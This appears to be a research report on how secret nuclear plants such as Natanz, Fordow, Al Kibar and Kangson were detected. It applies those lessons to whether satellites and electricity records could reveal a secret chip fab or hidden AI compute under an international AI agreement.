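A procurement lead was far more useful in Libya, because the CIA had an informant inside the supplier, the Khan network. The informant, a Swiss engineer named Urs Tinner, supervised the production of thousands of centrifuge parts for the network at a factory in Malaysia.

Tinner later said publicly that he had tipped off the Americans about the shipment that exposed Libya. In October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned freighter, was carrying parts to Libya that had come from the factory through Dubai. Its owner sent it to the Italian port of Taranto at the request of the American and German governments, and officials there removed five containers. They missed another, which Libya reported after it arrived in March 2004.

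Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It handed over centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and the bomb design it had bought from Khan, and American aircraft flew many of the most sensitive items to Tennessee in January. It also agreed to the Additional Protocol. According to the National Research Council, the nuclear programme had not yet produced any bomb material.

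Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States before the seizure, in March 2003, when it wanted to escape sanctions and could see that an invasion of Iraq was coming. But the seized cargo probably made it much harder for Libya to keep the centrifuges out of the deal.

Satellites could not have found Libya's centrifuge plant, because Libya had ordered the centrifuges but had not built a hall to put them in. The informant let the Americans act while most of the plant was still in crates or on order. This worked because Libya bought nearly everything from one network, which employed a man willing to talk. It is hard to say how early he talked, because the Swiss government destroyed many of the Tinners' files in 2007.

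### The mountain next to Natanz

Commercial satellites have photographed a mountain just south of Natanz for years, and outsiders still disagree about what Iran is doing inside it. Iran dug a small tunnel complex there in 2007. ISIS, the research group that had studied Natanz, published images of it that July. Iran never let the IAEA in. In *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes*, Albright and Burkhard (2025) report no evidence of centrifuges in the complex. They think Iran probably wanted to store uranium or centrifuge equipment there in an emergency. The tunnels then lay dormant for more than a decade.

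In the summer of 2020 an explosion, widely attributed to Israel, destroyed the workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, announced that Iran would build an underground replacement, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*. Digging began late that year under a higher peak, Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, which the Western press calls Pickaxe Mountain. Outsiders therefore knew about the project, and Iran's stated reason for it, from the start.

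The reason may be true but incomplete. The new halls are deeper than Fordow's, and Albright and Burkhard think they have room for a small enrichment plant as well as a workshop. Iran should already have reported such a plant under the modified Code 3.1, which it refuses to apply. Its only statement to the IAEA about the site, in 2021, was that it intended to carry out nuclear activities there.

Images have recorded almost everything that happened outside the mountain, but what is inside has to be inferred. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* tracks the construction of a wall around the mountain's base and notes water running out of one of the four entrances, which may have delayed work there. In February 2026, ISIS could see only one probable ventilation shaft and some power lines, and doubted that these were enough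 for enrichment, according to The Jerusalem Post. Analysts once made a similar argument about missing air-conditioning units at Kangson, and it proved unreliable.

Israel and the United States apparently did not bomb the new complex at Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025, perhaps because it was not yet operating. Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, later confirmed that Iran was still using it (Taddonio (2025), in *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain*). In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges there after the war (Norman, Peled and Ward (2026), in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*). DW reported that President Trump said that summer that the United States would "very probably" hit the area soon.

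In September 2026, after comparing six years of images, CSIS reported a surge in construction and more traffic on the site's roads than in any earlier year. It also thought the complex might not yet be able to enrich uranium, according to Iran International. This does not contradict the Israeli claim, since centrifuges could be stored there before the site is able to enrich. But Israel has published no evidence and has an interest in presenting the mountain as a threat. An IAEA visit could settle much of the argument, but Iran has never allowed one.

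### The sites that nobody can count

The National Research Council wrote in 2005 that American intelligence had noticed foreign weapons programmes early "in every known case", and had found the key plants before they made much bomb material. Because this claim covers only known cases, it leaves out any failures that were still undiscovered. Kangson, for example, may already have been enriching uranium by then, and the United States had apparently not noticed it.

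The same problem distorts the delays. Iran Watch assumes that a secret site runs some risk of detection every day it exists. Suppose the risk comes to 10 percent a year. Outsiders would then take ten years on average to find a plant. Now take a group of plants that all began ten years ago. Outsiders would have found

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

of them, after an average of about 4.6 years. Anyone who studied only those plants would think that discovery takes less than half as long as it really does, and would not know that a third of the plants were still hidden.

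Small plants are the most likely to have gone undetected. Iran Watch calculates that about 1,000 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, starting with uranium already enriched to 60 percent, could make enough material for five bombs in about 45 days. A state could use such a plant and dismantle it before anybody noticed. Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and Kangson were much bigger projects that took years to build, so they are weak evidence of how often outsiders would catch a small one.

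Analysts did not recognize Iraq's Tarmiya plant for what it was, even though it was large and used a great deal of power. They had stopped looking for the technology inside it. Analysts identified Natanz and Al Kibar partly by comparing them with plants they already knew, but that method fails when a state builds something they do not expect.

Fordow makes a guarded tunnel look like a strong sign of a secret plant, and North Korea's purchases make aluminium tubes look like a strong sign of centrifuges. Kumchang-ri and Iraq's aluminium tubes, which were both false alarms, weaken these conclusions. To know how strong the signs are, we would also need to know how often they turn up where there is no nuclear programme, but governments rarely publish the suspicions they drop. The known false alarms became public because Washington had staked its credibility on them, and there were probably many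 more that never did.

Libya is an example of the opposite bias. The Americans intervened before there was a plant, so a list of discovered plants leaves Libya out and makes evidence from purchases and informants look less useful than it is. The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how reliably outsiders find and recognise a finished plant, and leave out some of the projects that outsiders stopped earlier.

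Pickaxe Mountain does not fit into a list of detection delays, because outsiders do not know whether Iran is building a secret plant there. If Iran is building only the workshop it announced, outsiders have understood the site since 2020. If it is also preparing an enrichment plant, the delay is already about six years, even though satellites have photographed the mountain since digging began.

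## How long did each discovery take, and which evidence decided it?

Outsiders took from about six months to 16 years to identify the six plants described in most detail so far. For both suspicion and identification, the table uses the earliest known date for any outside party, often the United States.

| Site | Construction begins | First suspicion | Identification | Public disclosure | First operation | Detection delay | Warning margin |
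|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | By December 2001 | Around June 2002 | August 2002 | October 2003 (pilot plant); February 2007 (main plant) | 6 months to 2 years | 16 months (pilot); over 4½ years (main) |
| Fordow | 2002 or late 2006 | 2006 | Spring 2009 | September 2009 | December 2011 | 7 or 2½ years | Over 2½ years |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | 2003 (the project); 2005 or 2006 (the building) | Spring 2007 | Autumn 2007 (leaks); April 2008 (official) | Never; possible from August 2007 | About 6 years | At least 4 months |
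| First Yongbyon hall | April to summer 2009 | None known | November 2010 | November 2010 | November 2010 or 2012 | 17 to 19 months | Zero to over a year |
| Kangson, main hall | 2001 | 2010 | Between 2010 and 2017 | May to July 2018 | 2003 to 2005 | 9 to 16 years | Minus 5 to minus 14 years |
| Newer Yongbyon building | December 2024 | By June 2025 | June to August 2026 | June 2025 | About June 2026 | 18 to 20 months | Zero to minus 3 months |

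The Fordow row leaves out Iran's own start dates of 2007 and 2008 because satellite images suggest that work had resumed earlier. *Keeping up with the Kangs* (Lair 2026) gives more precise dates for North Korea, with Kangson's main hall completed on 5 April 2003 and the first Yongbyon hall on 21 June 2010. The second date probably refers to the exterior, since North Korea told Siegfried Hecker that it had finished the plant only days before his visit that November, according to Fox News. If so, the hall had its new roof for almost five months before his visit, and nobody outside the country is known to have suspected it during that time.

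Identifying a site quickly did not guarantee advance warning. Outsiders may have identified Natanz about as quickly as the newer Yongbyon building, but Iran needed at least another 16 months after that to start even its pilot plant. North Korea had finished the Yongbyon building by the time outsiders were sure what it was. Lair gives 1 June 2026 as the completion date, and Kim Jong Un toured the plant two days later, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).

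### Working out the dates for Al Kibar

American officials said that Syria probably began its reactor in 2001 and that they became sure of its purpose in the spring of 2007. If we take the middle of 2001 and April 2007, then

detection delay = April 2007 − mid-2001 ≈ 5¾ years.

The true figure could be half a year more or less, depending on when in 2001 the work began. Syria finished the outside of the cooling system in early August 2007, and the officials thought the reactor could have started at any time after that:

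warning margin = August 2007 − April 2007 ≈ 4 months.

The U.S. officials also expected weeks or months of testing, so the real margin was probably somewhat longer, but they could not count on that. One of them said in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* that once water reached the pumps, "this thing was good to go" as far as anyone could see from outside.

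Most of the delay at Al Kibar came before analysts found the building. They identified it as suspicious four or five years after construction began, then took another one or two years to learn what was in it. This second step was also slow elsewhere, taking about three years at Fordow and 12 to 14 months at the newer Yongbyon building. At Natanz it may have taken only six months, although the United States may have become suspicious earlier than published accounts indicate.

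### Who found the sites, and who identified them

The first lead, the identification and the public announcement of a plant usually came from different people, so several groups can claim to have discovered it.

| Site | What gave the cue | What identified the plant | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Satellite images and purchases, in an unknown order | The same evidence, possibly with help from an informant | Exiles named the site; ISIS published its likely purpose |
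| Fordow | Satellite images of an air-defence battery beside a tunnel | Human sources and covert operations | American, British and French leaders, after Iran's letter to the IAEA |
| Al Kibar | North Korean contacts and purchases, then a search of satellite images | Photographs from inside | Officials who leaked it, then the American government |
| First Yongbyon hall | None; North Korea offered a visit | What the visitors saw | Hecker and the New York Times |
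| Kangson, main hall | For the United States, unknown; for the public, a defector's report | For the United States, unknown; for the public, North Korea's photographs matched to satellite images | Albright gave the name, The Diplomat the location |
| Newer Yongbyon building | Satellite images, compared with Kangson | North Korea's photographs matched to satellite images | The IAEA |

Iranian exiles publicized Natanz, but the United States had already given the IAEA the site's coordinates. The belief that exiles find secret plants rests almost entirely on this case. The exiles' press conference still mattered a great deal. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) credit it with setting off one of the most intensive inspections in the IAEA's history. According to Arms Control Wonk, Newsweek quoted current and former American officials in 2005 who said that every major revelation the exiles claimed had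 reached the government earlier in classified reports, though these officials, like Powell and Tenet, were defending their own government.

Public accounts of who revealed Iran's enrichment were confused from the start. Digges (2003), writing three days after inspectors first saw Natanz, credited the Pentagon with revealing the site through satellite photographs the previous December, but ISIS had published them. The exiles later announced that John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, had credited them with first revealing Iran's enrichment. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that he became director only in April 2005.

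Independent analysts have a better record than exiles, and it is improving. In 2002 ISIS needed the exiles' directions, which Albright and Hinderstein called "crude", before it could look for Natanz in a commercial archive. In 2018 Jeffrey Lewis's team needed a name from a defector. In 2025 Lewis and Sam Lair were already watching the newer Yongbyon building when the IAEA announced its suspicions. But we can't tell whether they were ahead of any intelligence service, because governments seldom say when they first noticed a site.

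Satellite images drew attention to Fordow and the newer Yongbyon building, and probably helped draw attention to Natanz. At Al Kibar, analysts used them to find the building after other evidence had narrowed the search to one province. But no public account shows that satellite images alone identified any of the six plants. Satellites photographed the first Yongbyon hall throughout its conversion, but Milonopoulos and colleagues could trace the work in the images only because Hecker had by then seen the centrifuges.

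In general, identifying a secret plant takes evidence from inside it or from its purchases. Purchases helped identify Natanz, and human sources helped identify Fordow. At Al Kibar the photographs were decisive, though an official at the briefing hinted that intercepted communications had also contributed, telling reporters "you know we take pictures; you know we listen". In North Korea the evidence from inside came from the government itself. If Kim Jong Un had not allowed cameras inside, outsiders might still be calling the newer building a likely enrichment plant, as CSIS did in 2025, when it wanted more information to confirm the building's use.

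Evidence of purchases was less useful on its own. In North Korea it revealed a programme but not its location, and in Iraq it led analysts to conclude that a programme existed when it did not.

### The inspectors' record

Inspectors appear only once in the table, for publicising a building in a country they could not enter. Baker reviewed inspectors' wider record and found that basic safeguards, without the Additional Protocol, had failed to detect secret plants in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and purchases for a South Korean weapons programme.

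In Iraq, inspectors missed secret work even at Tuwaitha, which they visited regularly. Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA's team in Iraq, said that after the 1991 war inspectors found an entire research area "where safeguards inspectors had never been before", according to The Washington Institute. Iraq had done most of its secret development work there.

Basic safeguards were meant to account for declared material, and they have sometimes exposed cheating at declared sites. The first inspections in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. No state is known to have diverted enough material for a bomb from a plant under these safeguards, which Baker counts as a success. A state that wants a bomb therefore has a reason to build at an undeclared site.

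Baker found no major failure of safeguards backed by the Additional Protocol, but they had hardly been tested. He knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying the Protocol. Fordow may be a partial exception. If the Iranian archive is genuine, the tunnels for an enrichment plant already existed when Iran first applied the Protocol, from 2003 to 2006, and the IAEA did not find out what they were for. But little seems to have happened there in those years, so Fordow was not much of a test.

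The Protocol has helped when inspectors already knew where to go. While Iran was applying it again, the IAEA got access to three suspected sites, took swipe samples and found particles of processed uranium at all three. At least some of those visits followed tips from governments. The IAEA is slow to clear a country of suspicion. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

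Baker identified four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared plants. Intelligence tips prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the agency was using special powers after the war. None of the four investigations began mainly through the agency's routine work. Nearly all the evidence comes from countries without an Additional Protocol, so it may understate what inspectors can do with one.

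The newer Yongbyon building suggests that the agency now depends less on tips, at least for places it already watches. It had no inspectors in North Korea, so it relied on satellite images and public material, according to Reuters. Lewis and Lair noticed the same construction in commercial images, so the agency could have found the building without a tip, though a government may have privately given it one.

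Once satellites and informants have picked out a building, inspectors can take measurements and samples there and ask for documents, which intelligence services can't do. Baker compares this to testing pooled blood samples for a disease, where a cheap test picks out a few people for a more precise one. Even a false answer to inspectors can be useful. Iran said that nothing had happened at a suspected location during a certain period, and the IAEA used commercial satellite images to show that this was wrong.

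Inspectors also make an accusation more credible. Other countries may distrust a claim from a rival's intelligence service, especially one that won't reveal its methods, and Baker suggests that an IAEA finding can persuade them. At Fordow, inspectors confirmed the three governments' description of the design, but only because Iran let them in. Basic safeguards allow the IAEA to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it rarely does, and did not at Al Kibar even after Israel bombed the reactor.

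### Better images, and what AI might change

Commercial satellites now photograph much of the Earth daily. Deccan Herald's *Iran is moving key facility at nuclear site underground, satellite images show* calls this change since 2002 a "quantum leap".

In places they already watch, outsiders now notice construction much sooner than they used to. North Korea began its latest extension at Yongbyon in mid-September 2026, and *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (Zwirko, 2026) reported it on 29 September. The IAEA's public statement followed seven weeks later. On 3 December, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) reported that work had started on another large facility, next to the main reactor.

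Identifying a building's purpose still takes longer. Lair and two colleagues concluded that the September extension, an L-shaped strip eight to ten metres wide, was probably for centrifuges. Its location is awkward for them because it wraps around the control rooms and covers the old main entrance. But the images showed no internal walls even as the roof was going on, which made offices seem unlikely, and North Korea had already fitted 12 cascades into a nine-metre strip at Kangson. The analysts still wrote that the imagery "does not reveal the purpose of the addition". The two-month delay suggested by the IAEA's statement may therefore be an underestimate.

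The best result so far came from combining frequent images with knowledge of an earlier plant. In June 2025 Lewis and Lair, in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, measured the central hall of the newer building and estimated that it would hold 24, 28 or 32 cascades, depending on how tightly North Korea packed them. No one outside North Korea had yet seen a centrifuge there. A year later, photographs from inside indicated room for up to 28, but the analysts had needed those photographs to confirm what the building was.

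AI could help with the search. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe software that scans satellite images, combines them with heat measurements, or searches trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. They call early results promising, but warn that states disguise the features such software looks for. No public account credits AI with finding any of the six plants.

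Allison and Herzog worry most that AI will also help states hide nuclear work. A state that can get expert advice from a model may need fewer specialists, and one that can print centrifuge parts may need to buy fewer abroad. That would reduce the evidence from insiders and purchases, which better satellites can't easily replace.

They explored this race with a simulation. It gives concealment a score of 20 and detection a score of 50, then lets concealment improve along a smooth curve while detection improves in occasional jumps, as it did when the discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol. The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores:

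gap = concealment − detection

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)).

In the model, the chance of detection falls sharply over a fairly small range, from about 98 percent when detection is ten points ahead to about 12 percent when concealment is ten points ahead.

Allison and Herzog assumed that states would start secret weapons programmes at a rate of one every 20 years. They calculated the chance that at least one would go undetected within a decade, both if detection improves as it has in the past and if there is a crash programme to improve it.

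| Time for concealment technology to double | Detection improves as in the past | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16 percent | Under 1 percent |
| 25 months | 23 percent | 12 percent |
| 7 months | 33 percent | 32 percent |

The fastest case uses the doubling time that some AI capabilities had when the paper was written. The crash programme barely helps in that case, because concealment overtakes detection even with it. If states also made more attempts once they expected to succeed, the risk would rise to 76 percent without the crash programme, or 59 percent with it.

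These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can yet test, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast. To support their rate of attempts, they counted two new secret programmes discovered in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year, a count that leaves out any programmes nobody found. They also matched the detection curve to the IAEA's goal of a 90 percent chance of noticing a large diversion of material, which is a different task from finding a hidden building. The model has no dates for construction or first operation, so it can't be used to estimate how long a discovery would take. It still gives a good reason not to assume that delays will keep falling.

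### How far six cases can go

Outsiders clearly had a positive warning margin at three of the six plants. If these were random draws from all secret plants, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from 12 to 88 percent. Satellite images alone identified none of the six, as far as the public evidence goes. But if they could identify 39 percent of secret plants, the chance of seeing no such case in six would still be

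(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 5 percent.

Even these wide ranges are too optimistic, because North Korea built three of the plants and Iran two, the United States did much of the monitoring, and the table leaves out plants that nobody has found. An average detection delay calculated from it would therefore mean very little.

Kangson alone shows that a large plant can probably run for years before any outsider suspects it. Al Kibar shows that analysts can watch a building and still not know that it holds a reactor.

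The cases are weaker evidence of why some discoveries were faster than others. Better imagery, knowledge of Kangson's design and close monitoring of the location could each have helped analysts suspect the newer Yongbyon building sooner. To separate these causes, we would need a recent plant built somewhere analysts weren't already watching, and nobody has publicly identified one.

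## Would satellite images and utility records give away a secret chip factory?

Satellite images alone did not identify any of the six nuclear plants, but a chip factory, or fab, would be a very different target. A fab builds circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film, then with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating with ultraviolet light, and chemicals etch the pattern into the film. Ion beams adjust how well parts of the pattern conduct electricity. The wafer goes through these steps many times in a cleanroom, where filters keep dust out of the air. Another company usually packages the finished chips.

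Inspectors enforcing an agreement to limit AI might need to know of every fab that can make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Developers can spread training over many sites, but advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could monitor. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors who controlled all new chips would have to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement began. An unreported fab would defeat this plan. It could keep making uncounted chips for many years, whereas *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, an article of a draft treaty, puts the life of an AI chip at only a few years.

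### How much bigger is a fab?

A centrifuge plant uses remarkably little electricity. The National Research Council's example had 10,000 machines and drew 300 kilowatts, which is 30 watts for each machine. At that rate the main plant at Natanz, with its planned 50,000 centrifuges, would need

50,000 × 30 watts = 1.5 megawatts,

and Fordow would need

3,000 × 30 watts = 90 kilowatts.

Iran's older machines and their cooling may well need more than this, but even at ten times that rate, Fordow would draw less than one megawatt.

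The best public figures for an advanced fab come from Phoenix, Arizona, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building several. TSMC wanted American subsidies, so a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had to assess the effects on the environment. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) expects each of the first three fabs to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day at full production:

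2,850 megawatt-hours ÷ 24 hours ≈ 119 megawatts.

The ratios in brackets divide the fab's figure by that of the nuclear site.

| | One Arizona fab | Natanz, main plant | Fordow | Al Kibar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, square metres | 58,000 (cleanroom only) | 64,000 (0.9) | About 3,000 (19) | – |
| Electricity, megawatts | 119 | 1.5 (80) | 0.09 (1,300) | – |
| Water drawn, cubic metres a day | 18,000 | – | – | About 50,000 (0.35) |
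| Staff | 1,100 to 2,000 | – | – | – |
| Cost | About $22 billion | – | – | – |
| Building time | About 4 years | 6 to 7 years (0.6) | 5 or over 9 years (0.8 or 0.4) | About 6 years, never started (0.7) |

A dash means that accounts of the nuclear sites give no reliable figure. Fordow's area is an estimate that assumes one square metre per centrifuge. The fab's area is that of one phase of Fab 18 in Taiwan, which the Arizona fabs copy as closely as possible. TSMC says that cleanroom is about twice the size of a standard one.

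The staff and cost figures are averages for three fabs. The environmental assessment forecast 3,250 workers for all three, while NIST later gave a figure of over 6,000 manufacturing jobs. South Africa's secret bomb programme never employed more than 300 people at once, so one fab would need roughly four to seven times as many. The cost is a third of TSMC's planned investment of more than $65 billion. A state might pay much less, since TSMC gave its total investment in the eight phases of Fab 18 as just over 1.86 trillion Taiwan dollars, or roughly $7.5 billion a phase at the exchange rate of the time.

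In floor area the fab is no larger than Natanz. It differs most from the centrifuge plants in its use of electricity. The difference from Al Kibar is smaller, because a reactor needs a lot of cooling water. If the river water had warmed by ten degrees on its way through Syria's 25-megawatt reactor, the pumps would have had to supply

25,000 kilowatts ÷ (4.2 × 10) ≈ 600 kilograms a second,

or about 50,000 cubic metres a day. That is nearly three times what the fab draws, though almost all of it would have gone back to the river.

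A secret fab could be much smaller than the ones in Arizona, which AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* expects to process around 25,000 wafers a month each. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. Suppose each wafer gave 30 working chips of that kind. The state would then need

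20,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 670 wafers,

less than a day's output at the Arizona rate. A fab with a fiftieth of the capacity could supply them in about six weeks. If its electricity use shrank in proportion, it would draw only 2.4 megawatts. In practice it would probably draw more, because even a small fab needs at least one of every kind of machine and has to filter its air all the time. But the full-size fab is the easiest case for those looking for it, and a state that wanted only one large training run would have no reason to build one.

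### What would be visible from above

A full-size fab would be easy to photograph by satellite. TSMC's site in Arizona covers 1,129 acres (about 4.6 square kilometres) of formerly undeveloped desert. Beside the first two fabs are a central utility plant, a water treatment plant, a warehouse, and stores for chemicals and hazardous waste. Two suppliers are also building plants to provide gases. Builders have put in three main roads and a concrete drainage channel more than 90 metres wide in places. NIST quotes an outside estimate of over 20,000 construction jobs. Iran hid the important parts of Fordow in a mountain, but hiding a fab of this size the same way would have taken about 19 times the floor space.

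A buried fab would also have to get rid of its heat. Nearly all the electricity a factory uses ends up as heat, and each Arizona fab will also burn natural gas equivalent to another 17 megawatts. The total of about 136 megawatts of heat per fab is more than five times what the reactor at Al Kibar would have produced.

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. The Arizona fab's power draw is 12 times that threshold. The comparison is rough because analysts recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, and a fab's equipment is different. Scher and Thiergart also think satellites may be able to detect a fab under construction.

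Even so, a large building that uses a lot of power can go unrecognised. Iraq's Tarmiya plant did, although its 175-megawatt substation could have supplied more power than the Arizona fab needs.

Water would be easier to hide than electricity. The Arizona fab will return about 80 percent of its water to the city as waste, and TSMC plans to treat and reuse almost all of it. If the fab recycled everything it now expects to discharge, it would need only

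18,000 × 0.2 = 3,600 cubic metres a day

from outside. The treatment plant would take up space and power, but the city's water records would no longer stand out so much.

### One factory among hundreds

Most countries have no lawful centrifuge halls, so analysts who identify one there know that something is wrong. Fabs, however, are ordinary commercial buildings. China, for example, has many fabs that make chips for cars and household appliances. It also has data centres and display factories, and display factories have large cleanrooms and use many of the same chemicals as fabs. Analysts therefore have to decide whether a building is a fab and, if so, whether it makes chips that the agreement restricts.

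Identifying a building from satellite images is hard even for data centres, which analysts have studied much more than chip factories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives some rules for recognising data centres. A large hall surrounded by cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation is probably a data centre, while one with only trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. But layouts vary a great deal, and in hot countries the substation may be indoors. The same work found that images could expose gaps between what companies announced and what they had built, so inspectors could use them to test a cover story, for example by checking whether a supposed warehouse has a 120-megawatt substation.

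It may be impossible to tell from satellite images whether a fab that officially makes older kinds of chip is helping to make advanced ones. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article in a chip industry newsletter, uses satellite images to show Chinese fabs under American sanctions next to others that are not. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has two fabs joined by an enclosed bridge with an automatic track that can carry wafers between them. One makes advanced chips and is under sanctions, while the other is officially for older kinds of chip and so can import machines that the first cannot. Patel and colleagues infer that the two work as a single fab. That is plausible, since there is little reason to build a wafer bridge and not use it, but the images don't show what crosses it.

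A simple calculation shows how much this ordinariness matters. Suppose a country has 400 lawful plants that look roughly like an advanced fab, and one secret fab. Analysts have a test, based on images, that flags the secret fab 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a lawful plant 5 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the test is a good one by the standards of the nuclear cases. It would flag

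400 × 0.05 = 20 lawful plants,

so the chance that any one flagged plant is the secret fab would be

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4 percent.

The result changes a lot with the false alarm rate, the number of clues and the number of similar plants.

| Situation | Chance of flagging the secret fab | Lawful plants flagged | Chance that a flagged plant is the secret fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lawful plants | 90 percent | 20 | 4 percent |
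| The same, with 1 percent false alarms | 90 percent | 4 | 18 percent |
| The same as the first, with a second independent clue that is equally good | 81 percent | 1 | 45 percent |
| 10 lawful plants | 90 percent | 0.5 | 64 percent |

The last row is closest to Al Kibar. That site stood out in a thinly populated desert, but analysts still needed photographs from inside to identify it. A fab in an industrial suburb would stand out less.

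A second clue helps a great deal only if it is independent of the first. A large substation on a satellite image and a high reading on an electricity meter are largely the same clue, because any plant with one is likely to have the other. An unexplained purchase of lithography equipment or a report from an employee would add much more.

In 2025 analysts suspected within six months that a new building at Yongbyon was an enrichment plant, because its floor plan matched Kangson's. Chipmakers also reuse their designs. TSMC follows a policy called "copy exact" in Arizona, so anyone who had studied Fab 18 would have a good idea of what to look for. But a lawful fab would match the template as well as a secret one would, so analysts could use the template to find fabs but not to determine which ones break the rules. Analysts didn't have this problem at Yongbyon, where any new enrichment plant was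 cause for concern.

An agreement could make the template more useful by requiring states to list all their fabs. An unlisted building that matched the template would then look as suspicious as a centrifuge hall does now. A state making forbidden chips would have to disguise its fab as something else or hide the production inside a declared fab. Satellites would be little help against the second method, so inspectors would have to detect it.

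Inspectors could also rule out the false alarms. A 4 percent chance that a flagged plant is a secret chip factory is far too low to justify a public accusation, as the Americans discovered at Kumchang-ri. But if inspectors had the right to enter any flagged plant, they would have only about 21 to visit, and they could tell from the machines and wafers what each one made. If the state refused to let them in, analysts would have only the list of flagged plants.

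### The plants at Guanlan

Journalists have already identified an advanced chip plant using satellite images and human sources. In the spring of 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three factories in Guanlan, on the outskirts of Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* reproduces the opening of the report, which cites several people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images.

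The images showed that three factories in the same distinctive style had gone up quickly since 2022, but they could not show who ran them or what they would make. Human sources said that Huawei ran one of the plants itself, and that it would make phone and AI processors using a 7-nanometre process, which is advanced by Chinese standards. Two start-ups with close links to Huawei ran the others: SiCarrier, which develops chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, which makes memory chips.

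Later accounts of the report disagree about whether Huawei's plant was running. Heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says that Huawei had reportedly started it up. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) says that construction was nearly complete but that full operation was at least a year away, because Huawei planned to rely on untested Chinese machines. The second account fits the original report better, because that report opens by saying that Huawei "is building" the line. Photographs of a finished exterior would not show whether the plant was running. TSMC began its second Arizona fab in February 2022 but did not plan to start moving machines in until the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

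The Financial Times published its report about three years after construction began. There were earlier signs. heise online mentions rumours in 2023 that Huawei was involved in five chip plants, and Patel and colleagues described a Huawei network in October 2024. Huawei was building in a large city, no treaty required it to report the plants, and it seems to have done little to disguise them. Three years is therefore a poor guide to how long a state could hide a fab that it had real reason to conceal, though it shows that an advanced chip plant can be built openly for some time before the public learns who runs it.

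### What electricity records could add

Nobody seems to have published a study of how to find a secret fab from its electricity use, but Parshall has examined how to find hidden AI computers in the United States this way. Parshall starts with about 16 H100s, the smallest group of chips that a state would have to register under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). With their servers and cooling, these chips draw 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes.

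The method relies on the fact that power flowing into a line has to come out somewhere. If a utility measures the flow at the start of a line and at every customer's meter, any difference beyond normal losses points to a connection that nobody has reported. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used this kind of comparison against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. That averages

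850,000 megawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 97 megawatts,

rather less than one Arizona fab, and by Parshall's estimate the growers had spread it over some 4,000 sites. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

If the hidden computers have their own meter, their pattern of power use can also reveal them. Most businesses use much less power at night, but computers training an AI model run around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had demand that steady. The clue would be weaker for a fab, because data centres and metal smelters also run day and night, and a state could register its fab as one of those.

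The computers are much harder to find if they share a meter with a larger customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the computers it hides. For a 30-megawatt group of about 20,000 chips, that leaves around fifty industrial sites in the United States, including refineries, steel mills and some fabs. By the same rule, a full-size secret fab would need a host that used

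119 × 5 ≈ 600 megawatts,

four times the minimum for those fifty sites. It could hardly hide behind somebody else's meter. Fordow, at 90 kilowatts, would need a host of only 450 kilowatts, and Parshall estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of American sites big enough to hide a load about a third of Fordow's size.

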